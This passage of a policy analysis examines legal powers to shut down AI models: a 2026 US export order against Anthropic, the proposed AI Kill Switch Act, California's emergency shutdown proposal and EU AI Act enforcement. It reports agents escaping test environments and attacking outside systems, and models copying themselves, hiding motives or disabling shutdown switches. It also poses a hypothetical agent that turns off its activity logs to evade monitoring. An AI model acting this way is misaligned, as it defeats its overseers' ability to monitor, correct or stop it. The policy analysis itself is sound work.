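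The central legal question is whether someone who uses a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the department might have been trying to control. The department's case is strongest for the weights, which are clearly technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign staff at Anthropic. The department could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work. The department's case is weakest for access itself. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

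Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which examined the letter's text, was more sceptical. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and the department's 2016 guidance excludes merely potential access. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover.

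The department might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by training its own model on the answers. The essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but only with a lot of effort, and the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious, so it is hard to see why it should make every conversation with a chatbot a deemed export.

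The order also fits poorly with a regulation that Lutnick cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order applied to every foreigner. The shutdown resulted from the most legally doubtful part of the order, which went beyond the model weights. An order limited to the weights would have been on much firmer legal ground and would not have required Anthropic to cut off any ordinary users.

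Acting first is defensible. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) presents one reading in which a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export and settle the technical merits later. California's DMV also acts first when it finds an imminent hazard, but it must then give the company a prompt hearing, and Anthropic had no comparable right.

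### Notice, reasons and appeal

Four House members, two from each party, put the main procedural questions to Lutnick in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. They asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology.

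In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards, unless it formed that view only after the order.

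Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the requirement, with no published criteria for getting one, but in practice it negotiated. Customers and competitors had even less to base a challenge on, because the whole exchange took place in letters between the government and Anthropic. One company, Legion Legaltech, still sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the law protects the free flow of informational materials. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

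Without written reasons, nobody could rule out a political motive either. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, according to Fortune (2026). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government could best have answered the suspicion by publishing a finding about the danger and applying it equally to other models with the same abilities.

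In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June, at the government's request and without an export order.

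## The AI Kill Switch Act

The June order against Anthropic relied on an export law because no statute specified when officials could switch off an AI model. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would do so. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a means of shutting their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

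The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Which models and companies it covers

The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a company that owns its chips cannot avoid coverage by showing that it paid less. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 139 days. If the price fell to $1.50, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied. Cheaper chips could therefore allow more capable models to fall below the threshold, although DHS would have to update the definitions every year.

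To be covered, a company must also operate such a model or a system that includes one, offer it to others through an API or a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The bill exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These conditions apply to whoever runs and sells the model, even if someone else trained it. They could cover a cloud company that earns enough from hosting another developer's open-weight model, but not a developer that publishes its weights and sells no access. They also exclude a laboratory that trains a very large model but doesn't offer it to anyone, and a new company in its first year of sales.

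The bill is less clear about software companies that build products on another company's model. An expert interviewed by TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to exclude everyday deployers. It probably does exclude nearly all of them, but the bill doesn't explain how much of a product's revenue counts when the model is only one component. A very large software company might meet the threshold even though its supplier runs the model and only the supplier can stop it.

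### What a company must be able to do

DHS would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which it oversees. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to issue rules requiring every covered company to be able to:

- stop the model's inference, the computation that produces its outputs
- end users' access to the model
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk
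- shut the model down

When writing the rules, DHS must also consider a longer list of "deployment corrections", a term O'Brien and colleagues also used for their catalogue. The list includes throttling the model, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes throttling and disabling single capabilities as things companies would have to be able to do, but the Act's text would allow DHS to consider these measures and leave them out of the rules. A company that had prepared only the four required actions would then have few ways to respond narrowly in an emergency.

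The timetable is also odd because companies might have to build the switch before seeing the government's advice on how to build it. CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a model down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

### What would justify an order

DHS could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

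- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

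Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so DHS could act on a warning sign, such as an agent hiding its actions from a monitor, before any harm occurs. But the fourth kind is very broad, since an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the definition would let DHS find a covered incident on most days of the year, and the main limit on its orders would be that they must be proportionate.

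The definition is much narrower when people misuse a model. Suppose a company discovers that criminals are using its model to plan an attack on a water supply. If the model is following their instructions and hiding nothing from its monitors, DHS might have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage before it could order anything. The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, because officials feared misuse and nobody claimed that Fable 5 had escaped control or caused damage on that scale.

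The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is sensible in principle, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies should not fear a shutdown for testing. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not cover the kind of incident its sponsors cite. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. OpenAI could respond that the test was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could resolve this by specifying that the exception ends once a test affects outsiders.

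### From finding to review

An order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.
3. The company acts as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users as far as practicable, and confirms to DHS that it has carried out the order.
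4. DHS verifies this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review.
5. DHS reports to Congress on its finding, the actions it ordered and the company concerned.

The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS then has five days to decide. If DHS doesn't answer, the bill treats that as a refusal. The order stays in force during this process, which can take up to a week. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. As with California's robotaxi permits, the company first appeals to the body that issued the order. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June.

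The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. DHS would have to report its findings to Congress, but the bill does not explicitly require it to give the company written reasons. Customers who lost access to the model could not petition DHS. They might also struggle to judge whether the order was justified, because freedom of information laws would not cover non-public information that the company submits.

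DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just met the coverage test, with $500 million a year from its model, would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be nearly 15 times that daily revenue. The same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue for a company that earned $50 billion a year. The largest developers could afford to defy an order for some time if they thought it was wrong, though DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

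Another provision excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault that an engineer finds during a routine check. But if the shutdown system fails when DHS orders its use, that failure might also count as a technical defect, and the company could escape the fine by repairing the system after the emergency. The bill does not require companies to practise using the switch, although practice would be the simplest way to find such defects early.

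### One incident, five orders

Suppose a company sells an office agent to 40,000 businesses. Its engineers notice that the agent has been switching off its activity log on 30 accounts, because it finishes tasks faster without the log. All 30 accounts belong to one payments firm, which uses the log to monitor the agent. This is a covered incident because the agent has concealed actions from a monitoring mechanism, even though it has taken no money and damaged nothing.

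Under the bill, every order, however mild or severe, requires that a covered incident has occurred and that the action is proportionate to it. The table below shows the evidence that would make a stronger order proportionate.

| What DHS learns | Proportionate order | Must the company already be able to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switches off logs on 30 accounts | Suspend those accounts | Yes |
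| It does so wherever it can edit system settings | Disable its access to settings | Only if DHS's rules require it |
| It finds other ways to hide its work, faster than staff can check them | Throttle the agent so that staff can keep up | Only if DHS's rules require it |
| It hides its work even when throttled, but an earlier version does not | Suspend the new version and move customers to the earlier one | Yes for ending access, but only if the rules require it for the move |
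| Both versions hide their work, and one has gained access to its own weights | Shut both down | Yes |

DHS would not have to work through the table in order. If the first thing it learned was that an agent had gained access to its own weights, it could order a shutdown immediately. In milder cases the company would probably act by itself, and DHS would need to issue an order only if the company refused or moved too slowly.

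The bill does not define "proportionate". One reasonable interpretation is that a larger measure must prevent enough additional harm to justify the additional disruption. Suppose the expected harm in this case is $10 million if nobody acts, and that the three main options compare as follows:

| Measure | Share of the harm prevented | Cost of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend 30 accounts | 90% | $0.1 million |
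| Disable access to settings | 99% | $0.5 million |
| Shut the agent down | 100% | $40 million |

Disabling access to settings prevents another $0.9 million of harm for another $0.4 million in disruption, so it is worth doing. A full shutdown would prevent only another $0.1 million of harm and cost another $39.5 million. The shutdown becomes proportionate when 1% of the expected harm exceeds $39.5 million, so the expected harm must be more than $3.95 billion. The result depends heavily on how well the smaller measure works, and the company will usually know more about that than DHS.

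### The company keeps the switch

The bill would let the government give an order, but the company would carry it out and so remain the intervention owner. Anadolu explains that DHS would get no direct access to a company's servers and that there would be no universal switch. An intruder at DHS therefore could not turn off every large model in the country, and the people operating the switch would be those who know what else depends on the model.

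DW notes a disadvantage of the law, which is that it would still rely on profit-seeking companies to cooperate. If a company refused, DHS could fine it or take it to court, but could not stop the model directly. The bill also gives DHS no authority over others who could shut the model down, such as the operator of the data centre that houses the company's machines, unless they meet the coverage test themselves. An agent that had escaped to rented computers elsewhere might be beyond both the company's control and the order's reach.

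For hosted models, developers can evidently do much of what the bill requires. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after the June order. In September, OpenAI described a faster system, with 30-minute checks and a planned automatic shutdown, but a company's description of its own readiness is weaker evidence than a shutdown people could observe. Anthropic's shutdown was also an easy test, because nothing suggests Fable 5 resisted it. Some models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, so a shutdown should not depend on the model's cooperation.

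### The case for the bill

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. A supporter quoted by his office says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down at all.

The best argument for the bill is probably that a legal duty would give companies a reason to maintain a way of stopping everything at once, even if DHS never issued an order. Companies have good commercial reasons to build tools for blocking accounts, since they use them every week. They have less reason to maintain a full shutdown mechanism, which earns them nothing and which they hope never to use.

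Another supporter expects that developers will win customers and enter riskier markets sooner if they can monitor and stop their agents. That may be true, but it is a weaker argument for a law, because companies that expect this benefit would build the controls anyway.

The bill has attracted some support from both parties. By 5 October, PolicyRisk listed nine Democrats and two Republicans as cosponsors.

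### Objections to a government shutdown power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He expects companies to meet the government's standard and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" when they should be competing to be safer. The article compares this to commercial drones, where years of approvals and paperwork held American companies back while China came to dominate the market.

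The comparison with drones doesn't fit very well, because the bill would not require approval before a company released a model. The worry about a false baseline is more serious, because a company could pass an inspection by showing that it can end all users' access while neglecting the harder work of stopping one agent without disrupting a hospital. DHS could reduce this risk by including the smaller measures in its rules and checking that they work. Thierer would have a good point if DHS required only the four basic actions.

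Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He is surely right about fast incidents. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident, and even if DHS heard about it sooner, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before giving an order. An attack that lasts an afternoon would be over by then, so the company's own staff would have to stop it, and the bill would help mainly by ensuring that they had the tools. An order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks while the company refuses to act.

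He also worries that officials would abuse the power. AI models are a means of communication, so a mandatory switch raises questions about free speech, as a proposed "internet kill switch" did in 2010 before its supporters gave up on it. Under the bill, companies must be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the law or even the company's terms of service. DHS could order such a suspension only after a covered incident and in proportion to it. But covered incidents may be common, and the suspended user would have no right to ask DHS for a review.

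Supporters can reply that the government has already shown it can take a model offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A law with a required finding, a report to Congress and a route to court would then be an improvement. But H.R. 9917 would add a new power without removing the old one, so an administration that disliked the new procedure could still send an export-control letter. Supporters' argument would be much stronger if the bill made its own procedure the only way to shut down a model on safety grounds.

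In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object to kill switch proposals more generally, because they consider it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use it, because the bill names the official who gives the order and leaves the company to carry it out. It is less clear about what would be turned off, since a model may be running inside many companies' products at once. It is least clear about when a shutdown would be justified, because an unintended goal could be almost anything and nobody knows how a court would judge whether an order was proportionate. DHS could publish worked examples in its rules to show companies what to expect.

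People who think about security also worry about concentrating so much power in one mechanism. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), states an extreme form of this worry. Someone who stole the credentials for a developer's shutdown system could cut off all the developer's customers. But a company that hosts a model can already turn it off, so this vulnerability exists without the bill. The new risk would come mainly from adding remote controls in a hurry, which is another reason to doubt the 90-day deadline.

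### Businesses that depend on a model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. A company that uses one model to answer customers, check invoices and write software could lose all three functions because of an incident it played no part in. The bill requires the developer to notify users after an order, but gives them no advance warning and no compensation.

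DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but it has no separate duty to do so when it issues an order. Even so, a careless shutdown of a system that hospitals rely on would be hard to call proportionate. Moving customers to an earlier version would prevent much of the damage, as Anthropic's customers found in June when the older Claude models stayed online. That works only if the earlier version does not have the same fault and works with the customers' software.

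TechTarget reports that some companies have begun adding provisions such as kill switches to their contracts with AI vendors. Such a clause can give a customer the right to stop an agent on the customer's own systems, which is often the narrowest intervention available. The clause can't keep a model running after the government has ordered the developer to shut it down, so a customer with urgent work also needs a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand.

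### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would let companies decide whether to use it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Officials would have no shutdown power to abuse, but they also couldn't make a company use a working switch when it had commercial reasons not to.

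On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. Most of Paul's objection would not apply under the thresholds in H.R. 9917, since few medical software companies earn $500 million a year from a model that cost $100 million to train.

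Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways for organisations to find the agents running on their systems, verify who built them and monitor what they do. It would not create a power to order a shutdown, but it could make such a power more useful, because nobody can stop an agent without knowing that it is there.

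*The FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the broadest of these proposals. WLRN reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could therefore act before an incident and stop training as well as use. The Act is also clearer about how an order ends. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. H.R. 9917 could adopt those limits without changing anything else. A drawback of the FRONTIER Act is that a company could not ask a court to stop a provisional order.

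The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than federal law does, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for that version. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Any of these bills might have to wait for the new Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for laws on frontier model safety, and sees some Republican interest too. But President Trump, a Republican, would still have to sign them, and in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

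## California's proposed emergency shutdown order

California may pass a shutdown law before Congress does. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency. The report recommends that the state be able to order a developer to shut down a dangerous AI model immediately. The recommendations have no legal force, and lawmakers can't introduce bills to enact them until they return on 7 December. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build a way to shut down their models.

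### From the veto to the executive order

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, accept clearer legal liability for harm and build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill's text on LegiPlex required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a model. This requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and the bill largely let the company decide whether to use the switch.

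TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". According to R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, he wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. The second objection has some force against audits, since a model that summarises emails would have faced the same scrutiny as one that helps to run a power grid. It is weaker against a shutdown requirement, because a developer often doesn't know what its customers will use a model for and may need to stop it whatever the use.

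After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047. In June 2025 the group warned that AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms" and noted how quickly models had advanced since the veto. That year he signed SB 53, a compromise that required transparency but gave the state no control over models.

Governor Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state agencies until 16 November to consult experts and recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order did not require a kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*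 (2026) lists a kill switch among the subjects to be covered, along with continual checks by an independent organisation that it works.

### Several controls instead of one switch

The report proposed several layers of intervention instead of a simple on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Each company would work with its cloud providers to write a risk containment protocol, a technical plan for stopping its models. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* lists three measures the protocol would include and says a full shutdown would be the last resort.

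| Measure | What stops | What could still continue |
|---|---|---|
| Halt training | Work on a new or updated model | Use of models already released |
| Disable agents | Actions the model takes by itself | Ordinary conversations |
| Restrict access | Use by some or all customers | Training and tests inside the company |
| Shut the model down | Everything the developer controls | Copies on other people's machines |

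The Hugging Face breach shows why a single kind of shutdown might not be enough. OpenAI's agents attacked during a test of an unreleased model, so cutting off public access would have achieved nothing, and someone had to stop the agents themselves. If criminals were instead misusing a released model, halting the training of its successor would not hinder them.

More layers also mean more parts that can fail. If an incident requires all three of the narrower measures, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, all three will work only about 86% of the time (0.95³). A company could therefore pass a separate test of each measure and still be less prepared than the results suggest, so testers should also run the measures together.

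Independent verification organisations would do the testing. California created a legal framework for these outside auditors in September 2026 with a law called SB 813. Under the report's proposals, the state would set safety and security standards, and licensed auditors would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and send the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. For the containment protocol, the auditors would periodically check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

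Auditors need independence as well as access. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. According to CalMatters, the report suggests that the state could revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence, and could consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. Assigning auditors deals with the pressure more directly, because an auditor could report that a shutdown mechanism failed without worrying about losing the client.

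### When the state could step in

The developer would have the first duty to contain a problem. The state could issue an emergency order only if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, and only if the developer could not or would not act.

The order would depend on the danger, whatever its cause, so it could presumably cover misuse by people as well as misbehaviour by the model. The federal bill is weak on misuse. However, the June order against Anthropic would probably have failed California's test, because the public evidence did not point to an imminent catastrophe.

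The condition that the developer "will not" act is fairly easy to apply when a company admits the danger but refuses to give up the revenue. It is harder to apply when the company sincerely believes there is no danger, as Anthropic did in June. Officials would then have to decide whether the company was wrong before treating its inaction as a refusal.

Ordering a developer to act is pointless if it cannot do so. For example, an agent might have copied itself to rented machines that only the cloud provider can switch off. The containment protocol involves cloud providers in planning, but the law would also have to let officials send orders directly to them, or the emergency power could fail when the developer most needs help.

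An emergency order would take effect immediately, though the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction to suspend it. A company can usually object to a corrective order, such as an ordinary restriction on a robotaxi permit, before it takes effect. That procedure is better for a defect that officials can safely leave in place for a month, but it would be useless against an attack that may be over the same day.

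Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. This is a sensible limit, but an official who would be blamed if the danger returned has a reason to keep the order in place. Lawmakers could add an expiry date, like the 45-day limit on provisional orders in the federal FRONTIER Act, so that officials would need fresh evidence to continue the order.

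After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. These reviews could identify wrongful orders, but not cases where officials should have issued an order and didn't, because only an order would trigger an investigation. Cal OES would learn more if it also reviewed serious incidents in which officials considered an order and decided against it.

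### What a mistaken order would cost

A company that wins in court would still have lost business while it waited for a ruling. Suppose a full shutdown costs a large developer and its customers $200 million a day between them, while disabling only its agents costs $20 million a day. Suppose also that the feared catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the amount of damage at which California law begins to call a risk catastrophic. If a mistaken order lasts until a judge suspends it, the earlier rule for comparing wrongful and missed overrides gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which each measure is worthwhile:

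| Measure | Judge rules after 3 days | Judge rules after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 38% | 67% |
| Disable agents only | 6% | 17% |

For example, a mistaken full shutdown that lasts three days costs $600 million, and 600 / (600 + 1,000) is about 38%. As before, the calculation assumes that a justified order prevents all the harm and costs nothing. A larger potential loss would lower every break-even probability. If the loss were $100 billion, a three-day shutdown would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.6%.

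On these numbers, a demanding standard of evidence suits a full shutdown when the possible harm is near the legal minimum, but it is too strict for a brief restriction on agents. The law could require less evidence for the restriction. It should also specify what the evidence has to show. Officials might have compelling evidence that an agent has got into the controls of a dam, but not know whether it will open the gates. They could act if "compelling evidence" means proof that the danger exists, but might have to wait too long if it means proof that the disaster will probably happen.

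The table also shows that much depends on how quickly the court acts. A judge may have only a few days to understand a technical dispute in which the company has most of the facts. The auditor already assigned to the company could give the court an independent assessment if it had not recommended the order itself.

### A standby limit on automated AI research

One proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state would gain the authority to cap that use if it posed a catastrophic risk.

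Lawmakers would grant this standby power now, but no cap would apply until officials imposed one. Officials could then act quickly, without waiting for the legislature to pass a law after the danger had appeared. The disclosures would be useful even if officials never used the power, because they would show how quickly the practice was growing. They would also give officials a baseline for setting a cap and checking that companies complied with it.

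A cap would be a constraint and not an override, so its designers would have to decide in advance what counts as automated research. If an engineer spends all day approving code that a model has written, the company could plausibly count the work as human or automated. More efficient methods could also make the cap ineffective. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for automated research and the state cuts this to 5,000. If a better method then needs only half the chips, the research would return to its original pace. Officials would have to keep revising the cap, and they would depend on the company to tell them about the better method.

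The cap could also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that if the government classified AI research as secret, this would be "a classic prior restraint", meaning an official ban on speech before it occurs. American courts are very reluctant to allow such bans. They also regard restrictions on API access as a form of prior restraint, so the emergency order could face the same objection. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI, so the objection does not come only from industry. A cap on computing power is probably easier to defend than a ban on publishing results, because researchers could still say whatever they liked. An emergency order would be easier to defend if it were brief and a judge could review it quickly.

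### Who decides, and how far an order reaches

Newsom's summary gives the emergency power to "the state". The law will have to name an official, and none of the obvious candidates is ideal. Cal OES is used to emergencies and helped with the report, but it would also conduct the review afterwards, so it would be investigating its own decisions if it issued the orders. The governor could act quickly and would answer to voters, but one with national ambitions might be tempted to make a show of confronting an unpopular company. One reasonable arrangement would have the head of Cal OES issue the order and an outside body investigate it.

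California is unusually well placed to order shutdowns because some of the world's largest AI companies are based there. A state court can compel a company whose headquarters and senior staff are there to shut down its system, even if the machines and most of the customers are elsewhere. The state has less power over a developer in Beijing, or even in Seattle. It could forbid such a company to serve Californians, but an agent run by a customer in Texas could still attack a hospital in Los Angeles.

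An order that stopped a model everywhere would cut off customers in the other 49 states and many countries, none of whom elected California's officials. Developers would surely argue that one state may not legally control commerce in the others to this extent. An order limited to California would be easier to defend but would do little to stop most catastrophes.

The federal government may also object. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to override state AI laws, and the Governor of California criticized it in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override state law, so a federal law on shutdowns might displace California's.

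The report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers, as many open-weight models do, are hard to disable. Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would crush open-source AI, and the new proposal could revive that fear if developers had to prove that they could stop every copy. Lawmakers could avoid this by following SB 1047 and applying the requirement only to copies the developer controls, but the most widely available models would then be largely beyond the law's reach.

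### Supporters, critics and the timetable

Newsom mainly argues that the federal government has failed to act. The state's existing remedies are also slow. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach four months after the attack, in the same week the report came out. A lawsuit may punish OpenAI or deter other companies, but it can't stop an agent during an attack.

Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compared a compulsory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison fits the containment protocol, which the company maintains and normally uses itself. The emergency order is more like a fire marshal closing a building, and a company may reasonably want to know what evidence such an order requires and how to appeal it.

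Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation, but his reported remarks did not mention the shutdown power. He had helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after the 2024 veto.

R Street had already accused Newsom of inconsistency over an earlier executive order, signed about 18 months after the veto. It said the order imposed strict standards without the analysis he had once demanded. He can now reply that the evidence has changed, since agents have escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. This is a good answer on containment and emergency orders but less convincing on the research cap, because an agent breaking into a website is not evidence that a model can design its own successor.

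Newsom says the legislation is already drafted and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Saxena's article appeared on 26 November, so lawmakers, who return on 7 December, would have less than three weeks to settle the standard of evidence, the choice of official and the role of cloud companies. Missing Newsom's deadline would not end the proposal, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

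## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, take a general-purpose AI model off the market. These models can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office and deals with the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market. These powers are separate from the human-oversight duties in Article 14, which the EU has postponed.

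Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical or biological incidents among these risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, so some of them may not have to meet these duties yet.

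### From an alert to a recall

Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. An alert needs the votes of at least half the panel plus one, which Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) calls a simple majority. The Commission may then use its other powers but doesn't have to, and neither article sets a deadline for a response. It can also act without an alert.

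Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. The Commission sets the deadline and must warn the provider that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.

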